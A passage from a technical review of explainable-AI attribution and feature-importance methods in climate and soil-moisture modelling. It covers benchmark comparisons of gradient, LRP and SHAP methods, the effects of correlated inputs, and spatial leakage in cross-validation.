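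Because the function is a sum of one term per cell, the true contribution of cell $i$ is $C_i(x_i)$, measured from a baseline of zero. The network achieved an $R^2$ slightly above 0.99 on the test maps, compared with 0.65 for a linear regression.

Across the 100,000 test maps, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP with the z-rule all had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the truth. So did occlusion, which sets one cell to zero and records the change in the prediction. The gradient's average correlation was almost zero because it measures sensitivity rather than contribution. If warming a cell raises the target, the cell's gradient is positive whether the cell is warm or cold that month, but its contribution is positive only when the cell is warm. A researcher who reads a gradient map as an attribution map will get the sign wrong about half the time.

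The score of 0.8 is arguably the more important result. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients would both recover $C_i(x_i)$ exactly if applied to the true function $F$, so most of their shortfall must come from the network. The network predicted almost perfectly, but its output depended on individual cells differently from that of $F$. This can easily happen when neighbouring cells are correlated, because a network can rely slightly too much on one cell and too little on the next without losing accuracy. A later extension of the benchmark tests this possibility with stronger correlations. Real studies have far fewer than 900,000 training maps and much lower accuracy, so even an attribution map that is perfectly faithful to the network could be a poor guide to the climate.

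### Lost signs, ignored zeros and noise

The benchmark also showed a fault in the α1β0 rule. On one test map, the Atlantic lowered the target, but the rule gave the whole ocean a positive contribution. Suppose a cell sends +0.02 to one neuron and −0.05 to another, and both neurons raise the prediction. The cell's net effect is negative, but α1β0 counts only the +0.02. Every value on an α1β0 map is therefore zero or has the same sign as the network's output, so a reader can't tell which regions had the opposite effect.

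Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, extended the comparison to convolutional networks. They trained a network on 450,000 images of square and circular frames to decide which shape covered more area, and the network was right more than 99% of the time. In the true attribution, every pixel of a square counts towards "square" and every pixel of a circle counts against it.

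| Method | Correlation with truth, ocean maps | Correlation with truth, example shape images | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | about 0 | not comparable | Measures sensitivity; noisy in deep networks |
| Input×Gradient | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 | Noisy; ignores zeros |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 | Noisy; depends on the baseline |
| LRP, z-rule | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 | Noisy; ignores zeros |
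| LRP, α1β0 | 0.58 on one map, disregarding sign | 0.1–0.2 | Loses the sign; ignores zeros |
| LRP, composite | not tested | 0.8–0.9 | Ignores zeros |
| Deep SHAP | not tested | 0.5–0.6 | Noisy |

Input×Gradient and the z-rule have identical scores because they are mathematically equivalent in networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. Agreement between them in such a network therefore counts as only one piece of evidence.

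Some attribution methods can ignore inputs whose value is zero. The researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network so that all its predictions stayed the same. The shapes now had a value of 0 and the background −1. Input×Gradient and most versions of LRP assigned no contribution to the shapes and highlighted only their outlines. Integrated Gradients did the same when its baseline was an image of zeros. In environmental data, a change of units has a similar effect. Input×Gradient assigns no contribution to a soil temperature of 0 °C, even though freezing may be what matters, but it can assign a large one to the same temperature in kelvin (273 K).

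Whether this is a fault depends on the question, since an input of zero does contribute nothing compared with a baseline of zero. Many climate studies standardize their inputs so that zero means average conditions, which makes that comparison at least sensible.

In deep networks, the gradient can vary erratically from one cell to the next, which is called gradient shattering. The companion study tested this effect by training a deeper network to count atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, in simulated weather maps. The network correctly classified 62% of test cases as having no rivers, one, or two or more. For an example with two rivers, the attribution maps from the gradient, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and the z-rule were too noisy to interpret, but those from the composite rule and Deep SHAP highlighted the winds around the two rivers.

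Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the network based its decision on the rivers, and that this may make it more trustworthy. They may be right, but their conclusion relies on the methods whose maps looked right, and there was no true attribution to check those maps against. A noisy gradient map accurately shows the slopes of the network's output with respect to its inputs. If the network responds erratically to small input changes, a smooth map is easier to read but may hide that weakness.

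### Five tests for attribution methods

A benchmark can only test a network trained on invented data. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *Finding the right XAI method*, proposed tests that researchers can run on their own networks. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one to recognize the decade of a yearly temperature map from climate simulations of 1920 to 2080. They then scored attribution methods on five properties:

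- Robustness: the explanation should change little when a small amount of noise is added to the map.
- Faithfulness: masking the cells with the highest values should change the prediction.
- Complexity: the explanation should concentrate on a few features. (A high score means low complexity.)
- Localization: the highest values should fall in a region that scientists expect to matter. Here it was the North Atlantic, part of which cools as the rest of the world warms.
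- Randomization: the explanation should change when the network's weights are scrambled, or when the researcher asks about a different decade.

Each score compares a method with a random explanation, so 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect.

The properties are not equally good evidence that an explanation is correct. Randomization is a useful minimum requirement, because a map that stays the same after the weights change cannot reflect what the network learned. Complexity measures how easy a map is to read, and localization measures plausibility. If a network uses small signals from the whole globe, a faithful explanation should score badly on both. Every method scored 0.33 or less on localization. Bommer and colleagues acknowledge that they may have chosen the wrong region, or that the networks may not have relied on it.

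For the fully connected network, all the methods were similarly robust, scoring between 0.85 and 0.93. Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and the z-rule were the most faithful, scoring up to about 0.6. Gradient-based sensitivity maps were less faithful but changed more when the network's weights were scrambled. They scored low on faithfulness partly because the test masks a cell by replacing its whole value, while a gradient describes only the effect of a small change.

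The composite rule came closest to the true attribution for the shape images in the companion study, but it was less faithful than the other main attribution methods for the convolutional network that recognized decades. The shape benchmark may have favoured the rule, which produces smooth maps, because it treated the true attribution as uniform across each frame. A network could instead tell squares from circles mainly by their corners. Faithfulness tests are also imperfect, because a map with masked cells is unlike anything in the training data. Neither result is a good reason to adopt or reject the composite rule for every network.

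Methods that do well in these tests can still contradict each other. For the year 2068, Deep SHAP and the z-rule gave opposite signs to parts of the North Atlantic, even though both explained the same prediction relative to a baseline map of zeros. This can happen if the network's score for a decade rises as a cell warms and then starts to fall. Just past the peak, the slope is negative, so the z-rule gives the cell a negative contribution. The score is still higher than it would be with the cell at zero, so a method that compares those two scores gives the cell a positive contribution. Bommer and colleagues would choose the z-rule for this network and add a sensitivity map. Where the signs conflict, a researcher can also change the temperature of the whole region step by step and plot the network's output to see whether the response changes direction.

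## What correlated weather inputs do to explanations

Soil-moisture models usually receive several weather variables that carry much the same information, which can make an explanation misleading in two ways. The explanation method may misrepresent the model because it tests the model on combinations of weather that never occur. Or the method may describe the model correctly, but an equally accurate model would have given a different explanation. A better explanation method can help with the first problem but can't eliminate the second.

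### Why the weather variables move together

Vapour pressure deficit (VPD) measures the drying power of the air. It is the gap between the water vapour that the air could hold and the vapour that it does hold:

$$\text{VPD} = e_s(T)\left(1 - \frac{RH}{100}\right)$$

Here $e_s(T)$ is the vapour pressure of saturated air at temperature $T$, and $RH$ is the relative humidity in percent. Air at 20 °C and 60% relative humidity has a VPD of about 0.94 kilopascals (kPa). If this air warms to 30 °C without gaining or losing water, its relative humidity falls to 33% and its VPD triples to 2.84 kPa, so the warming alone changes three columns of the dataset.

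Sunny days are usually warmer, so radiation, temperature and VPD tend to rise together. The soil strengthens these links. Trok and colleagues note that dry ground generally comes with warm air, and dry ground also adds little vapour to that air. Outside the tropics, the seasons add further correlation, because all three variables tend to be high in summer and low in winter.

### Two accurate models that divide the credit differently

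Let $T$ be temperature and $V$ be VPD, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. Suppose that the soil-moisture anomaly (its departure from normal) is exactly $-T$. Model A has learned this relationship, while model B splits the effect between the two inputs:

$$f_A = -T, \qquad f_B = -0.5\,T - 0.5\,V$$

Model B's error on any day is half the difference between $V$ and $T$, so its mean squared error is $0.25 \times (1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.9) = 0.05$. The anomaly has a variance of 1, which means that B still explains 95% of it. Shuffling one input at a time gives these scores:

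| Input shuffled | Rise in A's squared error | Rise in B's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 2 | 0.55 |
| VPD | 0 | 0.45 |

Both sets of scores describe their models correctly. But a researcher who had trained only model B would conclude that VPD matters almost as much as temperature, even though VPD has no effect of its own in this example.

Model B's two scores also add up to only half of A's total. Permutation importance depends roughly on the square of an input's weight, so halving the weight cuts the score to about a quarter. If a model spreads its reliance over many correlated inputs, each can look unimportant even though the model would fail without the group.

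A and B are two members of a Rashomon set, and the set contains stranger models than these. Any model that moves a share $w$ of the weight from temperature to VPD has a squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(-T + (1-w)T + wV)^2\big] = 2w^2(1-r)$$

where $r$ is the correlation. With $r = 0.9$ and a permitted error of 0.05, $w$ can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. At −0.5 the model is $-1.5\,T + 0.5\,V$, which predicts wetter soil when the air is drier. It is exactly as accurate as B, so accuracy does not settle even the sign of VPD's effect. The permutation importance of temperature is 4.35 in this model, 2 in A and 0.55 in B. Fisher and colleagues proposed reporting the lowest and highest importance across the Rashomon set, a range that they call model class reliance.

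Model A is visibly better than the others here because the example has no noise. Real records contain sensor errors and the effects of unmeasured variables, which can easily hide a difference of 0.05. The models disagree most on days when temperature and VPD diverge. On a hot but unusually humid day with $T = 2$ and $V = 1$, A predicts −2 and B predicts −1.5. Such days would show which model is right, but if the inputs are normally distributed, only about 3% of days with $T = 2$ have a VPD that low.

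### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

Shapley values add a complication, because researchers can fill in an absent input in two main ways. Marginal (or interventional) Shapley values use background records, and conditional (or observational) ones use values that are likely given the inputs that are present:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\setminus S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

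On a day with $T = V = 2$, model A predicts −2. The marginal version attributes all of this to temperature, because changing VPD never changes A's prediction. In the conditional version, the expected temperature given $V = 2$ is 1.8, so the expected prediction is −1.8. If VPD comes first, it gets −1.8 and temperature gets the remaining −0.2. If temperature comes first, it gets −2 and VPD gets nothing. Averaged over the two orderings, temperature gets −1.1 and VPD gets −0.9, even though A never uses VPD.

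| | Marginal: temperature, VPD | Conditional: temperature, VPD |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | −2, 0 | −1.1, −0.9 |
| Model B | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

The marginal values clearly distinguish model A from model B. The conditional values are nearly the same for both because they depend heavily on the correlation in the data, and both models use the same data.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, describes a disagreement among researchers over whether to use marginal or conditional values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal values for almost all uses because they think conditional values confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland, who were concerned with risk management, object that marginal values depend on the model's behaviour at points where there are no data, and that these values can be implausibly large for highly correlated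 inputs.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values should depend on the purpose. They tested this on two problems. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value and set them to their averages one at a time, in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because some of the changes made under the conditional ranking were to inputs that the model hardly used.

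The second problem was to find the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated response to a cancer drug. The conditional ranking recovered more of the true genes. The model was a lasso regression, which tends to keep a few inputs from each correlated group and drop the rest, and conditional values also gave credit to the dropped inputs. Chen and colleagues found that using an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated inputs, had much of the same effect even with marginal values. So part of the conditional ranking's advantage came from compensating for the inputs the lasso had dropped.

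Conditional values also depend on which variables the researcher includes in the explanation, even if the model doesn't use them. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received credit and the other variables received less. They consider this useful because it can reveal that a model relies indirectly on a sensitive variable its developers left out. In model A, temperature's contribution is −2 if the explanation covers only temperature and −1.1 if it also covers VPD.

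*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) disputes Chen and colleagues' division and argues that conditional values are true to both the data and the model. That claim seems too strong. If a humidity sensor broke and reported the wrong VPD, model A's forecast would not change, and anyone checking the forecast needs to know that. The same paper accepts that marginal values would be better in a court case and conditional ones in a hospital, which is close to Chen and colleagues' position.

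For soil moisture, marginal values are better for finding faults in a model, while conditional values are more useful for identifying which measurements carry information about the soil. Neither establishes a physical cause. The term "interventional", which is used for marginal values, refers to changing a number in the model's input, not changing the weather. The label "SHAP" doesn't specify which version a study used, since Sundararajan and Najmi counted at least four definitions of the Shapley value for explaining models.

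### Shuffling forces models to extrapolate

Models A and B are simple formulas that give sensible answers for any temperature and VPD, but a random forest or neural network may not. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that shuffling a correlated input forces a model to predict where it had little or no training data. The 2021 journal version, *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*, added Zhou as a third author.

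Hooker and Mentch's main simulation had ten inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the target was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The first five inputs all had a weight of 1, so they should have been equally important. The first two had a correlation of 0.9 and the rest were independent. Hooker and Mentch trained models on 2,000 records and repeated the simulation 50 times. With random forests and neural networks, the two correlated inputs ranked above the other three with the same weight, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. With linear regression, the inputs ranked in the correct order.

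A simpler simulation shows how this happens in a forest. The target was $x_1$ plus noise, $x_2$ had no effect, and the two inputs had a correlation of 0.9. Nearly all the training records therefore had similar values of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Shuffling $x_2$ produced many records with one input high and the other low, a combination missing from the training data. As with Apley's decision tree, the predictions for these records come from training records elsewhere. If a record with a low $x_1$ gets a high $x_2$, some trees will predict from training records in which both are high. The prediction then changes a lot, which makes $x_2$ appear important.

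Importance scores from neural networks were also inflated, but for a different reason. Networks trained on the same kind of data agreed along the diagonal but varied widely in the corners, and this variation raised the scores. As Hooker and Mentch added training records, the distortion disappeared when the correlation was weak but shrank more slowly when it was strong.

Extrapolation raises the scores of correlated inputs, whereas the credit sharing in model B lowers them. Both effects may occur in a real model, so a researcher can't correct a ranking simply by moving the correlated inputs up or down.

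Extrapolation affects marginal SHAP values too. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give an extreme example from the Boston housing data, a set of 506 house-price records. Their most accurate model, a linear regression with pairwise interactions, had an $R^2$ of 0.92 on test data. It predicted a price of \$6,000 for a house worth \$8,800, yet SHAP gave the property-tax rate a contribution of +\$448,000. One of the artificial records used in the calculation had a predicted price of about −\$1 million.

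Shuffling gave equally odd results for this regression. The share of land zoned for large plots had an importance of about 220, more than twice the variance of the prices. When the researchers restricted the shuffling to plausible combinations, its importance fell to 0.72. The linear regression in Hooker and Mentch's simulation avoided this problem because it had no interaction terms, which multiply inputs together and can produce huge values for impossible combinations.

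The random forest's scores changed much less. A forest averages target values from its training data, so it can't predict a price of −1,000. For the neural network, the same two inputs still ranked highest when shuffling was restricted, but unrestricted shuffling had made one of their scores about four times too high. Extrapolation can therefore distort scores severely or hardly at all, depending on the model.

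### Do networks differ, or do the methods fail?

In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two problems for gridded inputs. They extended the synthetic ocean-temperature benchmark, in which the true attributions are known, using maps of 460 ocean cells. They started from the correlations in real sea-surface temperatures and strengthened them step by step, giving nine levels. At each level they made training sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 maps and trained ten networks on each set, for a total of 360 networks. The ten networks trained on each set differed only in their random starting weights.

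They then used Input×Gradient and KernelSHAP to explain 100 training maps and 100 validation maps for each network. They also tried LIME, but dropped it because its results barely agreed with the truth. KernelSHAP needed 10,000 model runs per map to give consistent results across repeated calculations.

With 1,000 training maps, the average agreement between the attributions and the truth did not fall as correlation increased, and at first it rose. Krell and colleagues had expected it to fall. They suspect it didn't because correlated maps are smoother and make the prediction task easier. But agreement varied considerably more between networks at higher correlation, with a sharp increase from the sixth level. Networks with similar accuracy produced some attribution maps that were very close to the truth and others that were far from it.

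Krell and colleagues used two tests of faithfulness to find out why. One sets 50 random cells to zero and checks whether the change in the prediction matches the sum of those cells' attributions. The other changes one cell at a time. The scores on both tests barely changed as the correlation increased, so they conclude that the attributions still described the networks reasonably well and that the networks had learned different functions.

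Both tests change cells without regard to their neighbours, which weakens this conclusion. They check whether an attribution matches the network's behaviour on unrealistic maps, so an attribution that depends on extrapolation could still pass.

A second piece of evidence, independent of those tests, comes from combining neighbouring cells into blocks. Agreement with the truth improved substantially with blocks of just 2×2 cells, so much of the disagreement was local, with one network relying on a cell and another on the cell next to it. The researchers also calculated the block attributions in two ways, by running SHAP on whole blocks and by adding up SHAP values for single cells. The results were nearly identical, but they should have differed if SHAP had been mishandling the correlation within blocks.

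More training data also helped. With a million maps, the attributions were close to the truth at every level of correlation. Climate scientists usually have far fewer, because even a thousand monthly maps take 83 years of records and a million would take 83,000.

The study also suggests that in real data, where the true attribution is unknown, disagreement between networks' attributions may be a sign that they are wrong. The more the ten networks' attributions for a map agreed with each other, the more they tended to agree with the truth, and the relationship was roughly linear. Krell and colleagues caution that it may not hold for other datasets and network designs, since all the networks were fully connected and the target had no interactions between cells.

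### A fog forecast that changes with the grouping

An earlier study by the same lead author, *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* (Krell, Kamangir and colleagues, 2023), shows what can happen when patterns across cells matter. It examined FogNet, a convolutional network that forecasts fog at an airport on the Texas coast 24 hours ahead. FogNet's input is a stack of 384 maps, each with 32×32 cells. The maps fall into five groups of physically related variables. The researchers calculated permutation importance for small patches within each map, for whole maps and for the five groups.

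One group contains temperature and relative humidity at a series of heights. Its importance was close to zero when the researchers shuffled small patches, but substantial when they shuffled the whole group together. This makes physical sense because fog often forms under a temperature inversion, in which the air gets warmer with height, and no single temperature map shows an inversion. In *The Influence of Feature Aggregation for Explainable AI for High-Dimensional Geoscience Applications*, a set of slides on the same work, Krell, Kamangir and colleagues attribute about 20% of FogNet's performance to this group, though one slide mislabels it as wind.

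The group with surface moisture and vertical air motion showed the opposite pattern. It ranked first of the five in importance when the researchers summed the scores for patches or maps, and last when they shuffled whole groups. A forecaster could therefore draw opposite conclusions from two charts of the same network made with the same method.

In the 360-network study, summing the attributions of individual cells gave the same result as computing attributions for whole blocks. Two differences between the studies probably explain the contrast. First, the synthetic target was a plain sum over cells, so it contained nothing like an inversion, which depends on the difference between two levels. Second, the studies summed different quantities. SHAP values divide a prediction among the inputs and are designed to be summed, but permutation scores are not. In model B, the permutation scores for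 temperature and VPD sum to 1.00, while shuffling both together raises the error by 1.90.

The FogNet researchers sensibly recommend comparing several groupings and treating each as a different question about the network. The drop in importance from groups to patches suggests that FogNet uses large-scale patterns, but nobody knows the true explanation for FogNet. The fine-scale scores were also unstable. Three repeats of the patch shuffling gave maps with little similarity, although the rankings of whole maps were fairly consistent.

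### Remedies and their costs

The worked example shows what four common remedies do. The scores are rises in squared error.

| Remedy | Result | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Prune temperature and keep VPD | VPD 1.62 | VPD gets the credit for temperature |
| Shuffle both inputs together | 2.00 for A, 1.90 for B | No separate scores |
| Refit the best model without one input | Temperature 0.19, VPD 0 | At least one new model per input |
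| Redraw one input given the other | A: temperature 0.38, VPD 0; B: temperature 0.19, VPD 0 | Requires a model of how the inputs depend on each other |

The simplest remedy is pruning, which means removing redundant inputs before training. Hunt and Turner (2023) did this in *Using interpretable gradient-boosted decision-tree ensembles to uncover novel dynamical relationships*, a study of 242 storms of the Indian monsoon. They looked for inputs whose correlation was stronger than about 0.71 in either direction ($r^2 > 0.5$) and removed six, which left at most 37 for each model. They kept a few highly correlated inputs because these described different physical properties, such as cloud depth and spread.

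A second step tested whether one input could replace another in a model. Hunt and Turner trained a model on each input alone, then fed it each of the other inputs instead. If the substitute still explained at least half the variance of the original model, they removed the input with the lower average absolute SHAP value. This removed soil moisture in the top layer from some models and moisture in the layer below from others. The remaining layer represents both, so its presence is not evidence that the storms respond to that depth in particular.

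The threshold of 0.5 is a convention, and inputs with correlations below it can still share credit. At a correlation of 0.7, a model can move 29% of the weight to the wrong input and still explain 95% of the variance, according to the formula for the Rashomon set. Checking inputs in pairs can also miss redundancy among three or more. VPD can be calculated exactly from temperature and relative humidity, but it may share no more than half its variance with either one. Hunt and Turner treat the low importance of two wind and humidity gradients as fairly robust partly because neither step removed them, but these limits make that weaker evidence than it seems.

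Grouping correlated inputs, so that they are shuffled or attributed together, gives nearly the same score for models A and B, which removes most of the disagreement within the Rashomon set. It also takes little computation. However, a single score for "atmospheric dryness and heat" cannot show whether VPD adds any information beyond temperature. Someone also has to choose the groups, and FogNet shows how much the results depend on that choice. Physical groups chosen before seeing the results are a reasonable default for correlated weather columns, and blocks of 2×2 cells are a good first check for maps.

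Refitting the model without an input avoids extrapolation, because every model uses only real combinations of inputs. In Hooker and Mentch's example of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important when they shuffled it in a trained forest, but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and trained the forest again. The data also include a "feels-like" temperature, which the retrained forest probably used instead.

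A relevant input can therefore have a low refitting score. Without temperature, the best model in the worked example is $-0.9\,V$, which still explains 81% of the variance. If three inputs are nearly interchangeable, refitting can give all three a score close to zero. Removing all three together and refitting shows how much they contribute as a group.

Refitting also explains the data more than it explains the original model, and it can take too long to be practical. FogNet took more than two hours to train, so retraining it to test each of its 393,216 input values would take over 786,000 hours, or about 90 years. The researchers refitted it only for the five groups.

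**Conditional methods.** Instead of shuffling an input freely, a researcher can redraw it from values that are plausible given the others. Borgonovo and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Convert each input to a normal distribution by rank.
2. Predict the input of interest from all the others.
3. Shuffle only the part that the prediction missed.
4. Add the prediction back and convert the result to the original units.

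In Hooker and Mentch's ten-input simulation, the correct conditional importance of each correlated input is 0.033, compared with 0.167 when all the inputs are independent. The new method's estimates were close to 0.033 for linear regression and neural networks, and more variable for random forests. A conditional score measures only the information that an input doesn't share with the others, so it can't replace an audit of what the model computes. For example, it gives VPD a score of zero even in model B, which uses VPD.

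The method's guarantee also requires the inputs to have a Gaussian copula, meaning that they follow a joint normal distribution after the conversion by rank. Daily rain may not fit this structure because it has many zeros. Results can also depend strongly on the method. For the zoning variable in the Boston data, a second conditional method from the same paper gave a score of 54 instead of 0.72. Exact conditional Shapley values take even more computation, because the calculation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and Chen and colleagues found that sampled estimates converge more slowly when the correlation is high.

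**Comparing retrained models.** Training ten networks and comparing their attributions shows directly how much an explanation would change with another equally good model. None of the other remedies does this, but it takes ten times as much computation as training one network. If the attributions disagree, the data and training procedure don't determine which input the model uses, and a ranking from any one network should carry little weight.

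Agreement between models trained with different random seeds is harder to interpret, because changing the seed explores only part of the Rashomon set. A regression with a strong penalty on large weights will divide the attribution between temperature and VPD, so ten such models will give similar attributions and all be wrong about VPD. Changing the model type and penalty strength, and resampling the training years, is a more demanding test than changing the seed.

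## What spatial autocorrelation does to validation and importance scores

Comparing importance scores across equally accurate models only makes sense if the accuracy figures are right. In environmental studies, these figures are often too high because nearby places have similar soil, weather and vegetation. If a test site is next to a training site, a model can predict its soil moisture well without having learned how soil wets and dries. Inputs that identify the location then get high importance scores.

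### Measuring spatial autocorrelation

Spatial autocorrelation is the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. The usual measure is Moran's I. For $n$ sites with values $x_i$ and a mean of $\bar x$,

$$I = \frac{n}{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}} \cdot \frac{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}(x_i-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x)}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

In the simplest version, the weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 if sites $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. A pair of neighbours adds to the sum if both are above average or both are below it, and subtracts from the sum if one is above and the other below. A result near 1 means that neighbours are alike, a result near 0 means there is no pattern, and a result near −1 means that high and low values alternate like the squares of a chessboard.

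Suppose six probes in a line down a hillside read 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.26, 0.28 and 0.30 m³/m³. The mean is 0.20 and the squared deviations sum to 0.040. The products of the deviations for the five neighbouring pairs sum to 0.022. Counting each pair in both directions doubles this to 0.044 and gives a total weight of 10, so Moran's I is (6 / 10) × (0.044 / 0.040) = 0.66. The same six readings in the order 0.10, 0.30, 0.12, 0.28, 0.14, 0.26 give a Moran's I of −0.98.

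To find how far the similarity extends, which Moran's I doesn't show, researchers plot a variogram of how much pairs of sites differ at each distance. The distance at which the curve levels off is the range of the autocorrelation.

### How a random split rewards the wrong inputs

In cross-validation, a researcher divides the records into groups called folds, trains the model on all but one fold, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this until every fold has been used for testing. The standard method assigns records to folds at random. With ten folds and 1,000 daily records from each of 100 stations, every station has about 900 records in the training data and 100 in the test data.

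If every station has a different elevation, a random forest that receives elevation as an input can use it to identify the station and learn that station's average moisture, even if elevation doesn't affect soil moisture. Suppose soil moisture has a variance of 1, of which 0.7 comes from lasting differences between stations, 0.2 from the weather and 0.1 from noise. Suppose also that the model has learned the effect of the weather exactly and uses elevation only to look up station averages.

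| | Random test records | New stations |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ with elevation as an input | 0.90 | −0.50 |
| $R^2$ without elevation | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Rise in squared error when elevation is shuffled | 1.40 | 0 |
| Rise in squared error when weather is shuffled | 0.40 | 0.40 |

On the random test records, the model's only error is the noise. At a new station, it predicts the average of some training station that happens to have a similar elevation. Its squared error there is 2 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.5, which is worse than always predicting the overall mean. Elevation is by far the most important input in the first column and useless in the second. Measuring permutation importance on test records is normally good practice, but it doesn't reveal this problem because the test records come from the training stations.

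Coordinates, elevation and long-term climate averages are especially likely to cause this problem. They are constant at each site and vary smoothly across space, so a model can use them to identify a site and its neighbours. Distance from water has the same properties. It ranked first in summer in the random forest for Iran's 609 catchments, but that study used a random split, so the variable may rank high partly because it identifies catchments.

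Information leaks through time in the same way. Soil moisture changes little on most days, and a random split may put Tuesday in the test data and Monday and Wednesday in the training data. If 75% of a continuous daily record goes into training, about 94% of the test days have at least one adjacent day in the training data. A model can then interpolate between training days if its inputs identify the date, as the year and day of the year do. A random split is therefore a fair test of filling gaps in an old record but a poor test of forecasting, because a forecaster only has readings from earlier days.

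### Soil moisture in later years and at new stations

*Ensemble of optimised machine learning algorithms for predicting surface soil moisture content* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compares these splits unusually clearly. The study estimated daily soil moisture at a depth of 5 centimetres, using records from 1,722 stations around the world between 2000 and 2018. It used 19 inputs, including latitude, longitude, elevation, year and day of the year.

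The researchers set aside 148 stations, about a tenth of each monitoring network, and the last 30% of the records from the other stations. They randomly split the remaining records into three quarters for training and one quarter for testing. The table gives $R^2$ on each test set for six of their eight models.

| Model | Random records | Later years | New stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
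| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Neural network | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Boosted trees (AdaBoost) | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Linear regression | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

The nearest-neighbours model finds the most similar training records and averages their soil moisture. With coordinates and dates among the inputs, many of those records probably come from the same station a few days earlier or later. The model ranked first of eight when tested on random records but seventh when tested at new stations, where linear regression did better. AdaBoost rose from sixth to first. Linear regression's results barely changed, because a model with one coefficient per input has little capacity to memorize stations.

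Even the results in the last column may be too favourable for a global map. Han and colleagues took the new stations from networks that also supplied training data, so many new stations probably have training stations nearby. Their preferred combination of three models had a root-mean-square error of 0.036 m³/m³ on random records and 0.078 at new stations. They compare the first figure with the published errors of other soil-moisture products, but the second is more relevant to their proposed global map.

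The drop can be as large within a single farm. Meyer, Reudenbach and colleagues (2018), in *Improving performance of spatio-temporal machine learning models using forward feature selection*, modelled soil water at the R.J. Cook Agronomy Farm in the United States. $R^2$ was 0.92 with random cross-validation and 0.49 when they tested on locations left out of training. They blamed "misleading variables". When they chose inputs by how well the model predicted left-out locations, $R^2$ at those locations rose to 0.55.

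By contrast, *Geographically Weighted Quantile Machine Learning for Probabilistic Soil Moisture Prediction* (Oulaid, Harris and colleagues, 2025) found only a small drop at 15 stations on an English research farm. For fields of high-sugar grass, the best $R^2$ fell from 0.85 on a random split to 0.81 with that land use left out of training. But all the stations are within about 1.5 kilometres of each other, so they have nearly the same weather, and readings from the other fields on the same days stayed in the training data. Some fields also changed land use during the study, so the training data could include the same station in other years. The test shows that the model transfers between land uses on this farm, which is much easier than transferring to another farm.

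### Land cover and leaf area in a German forest

Meyer, Reudenbach and colleagues (2019) show the effect on importance scores clearly in *Importance of spatial predictor variable selection in machine learning applications*. They trained random forests for two tasks at a research forest in Hessen, Germany. One model classified land cover in an aerial image, using about 185,000 pixels from hand-drawn patches of beech, grassland, water and seven other classes. The other estimated leaf area index, the number of layers of leaves above the ground, from 824 satellite pixels in 11 clusters. Both models used colour or infrared measurements, elevation, slope, aspect, latitude and longitude.

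Random cross-validation put pixels from the same patch or cluster into both the training and test data. Spatial cross-validation tests a model on places kept apart from the training places. For this, the researchers left out one of 20 blocks of land or one of the 11 clusters at a time. The land-cover scores below are kappa values, which measure agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

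| How the inputs were chosen | Land cover, random | Land cover, spatial | Leaf area $R^2$, random | Leaf area $R^2$, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | above 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Dropping the least important | above 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Forward selection, random folds | above 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Forward selection, spatial folds | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

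Latitude, longitude and elevation were the three most important inputs in both random forests trained on the full set of inputs. Forward selection starts with the best pair of inputs and adds others one at a time, as long as the cross-validation error falls. It left out all three with spatial folds but included them with random folds. For land cover, the selection with random folds also left out every colour measurement.

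Dropping the least important inputs didn't help because the inputs causing the problem ranked at the top. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), which describes software for spatial selection, compares such spurious success to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner.

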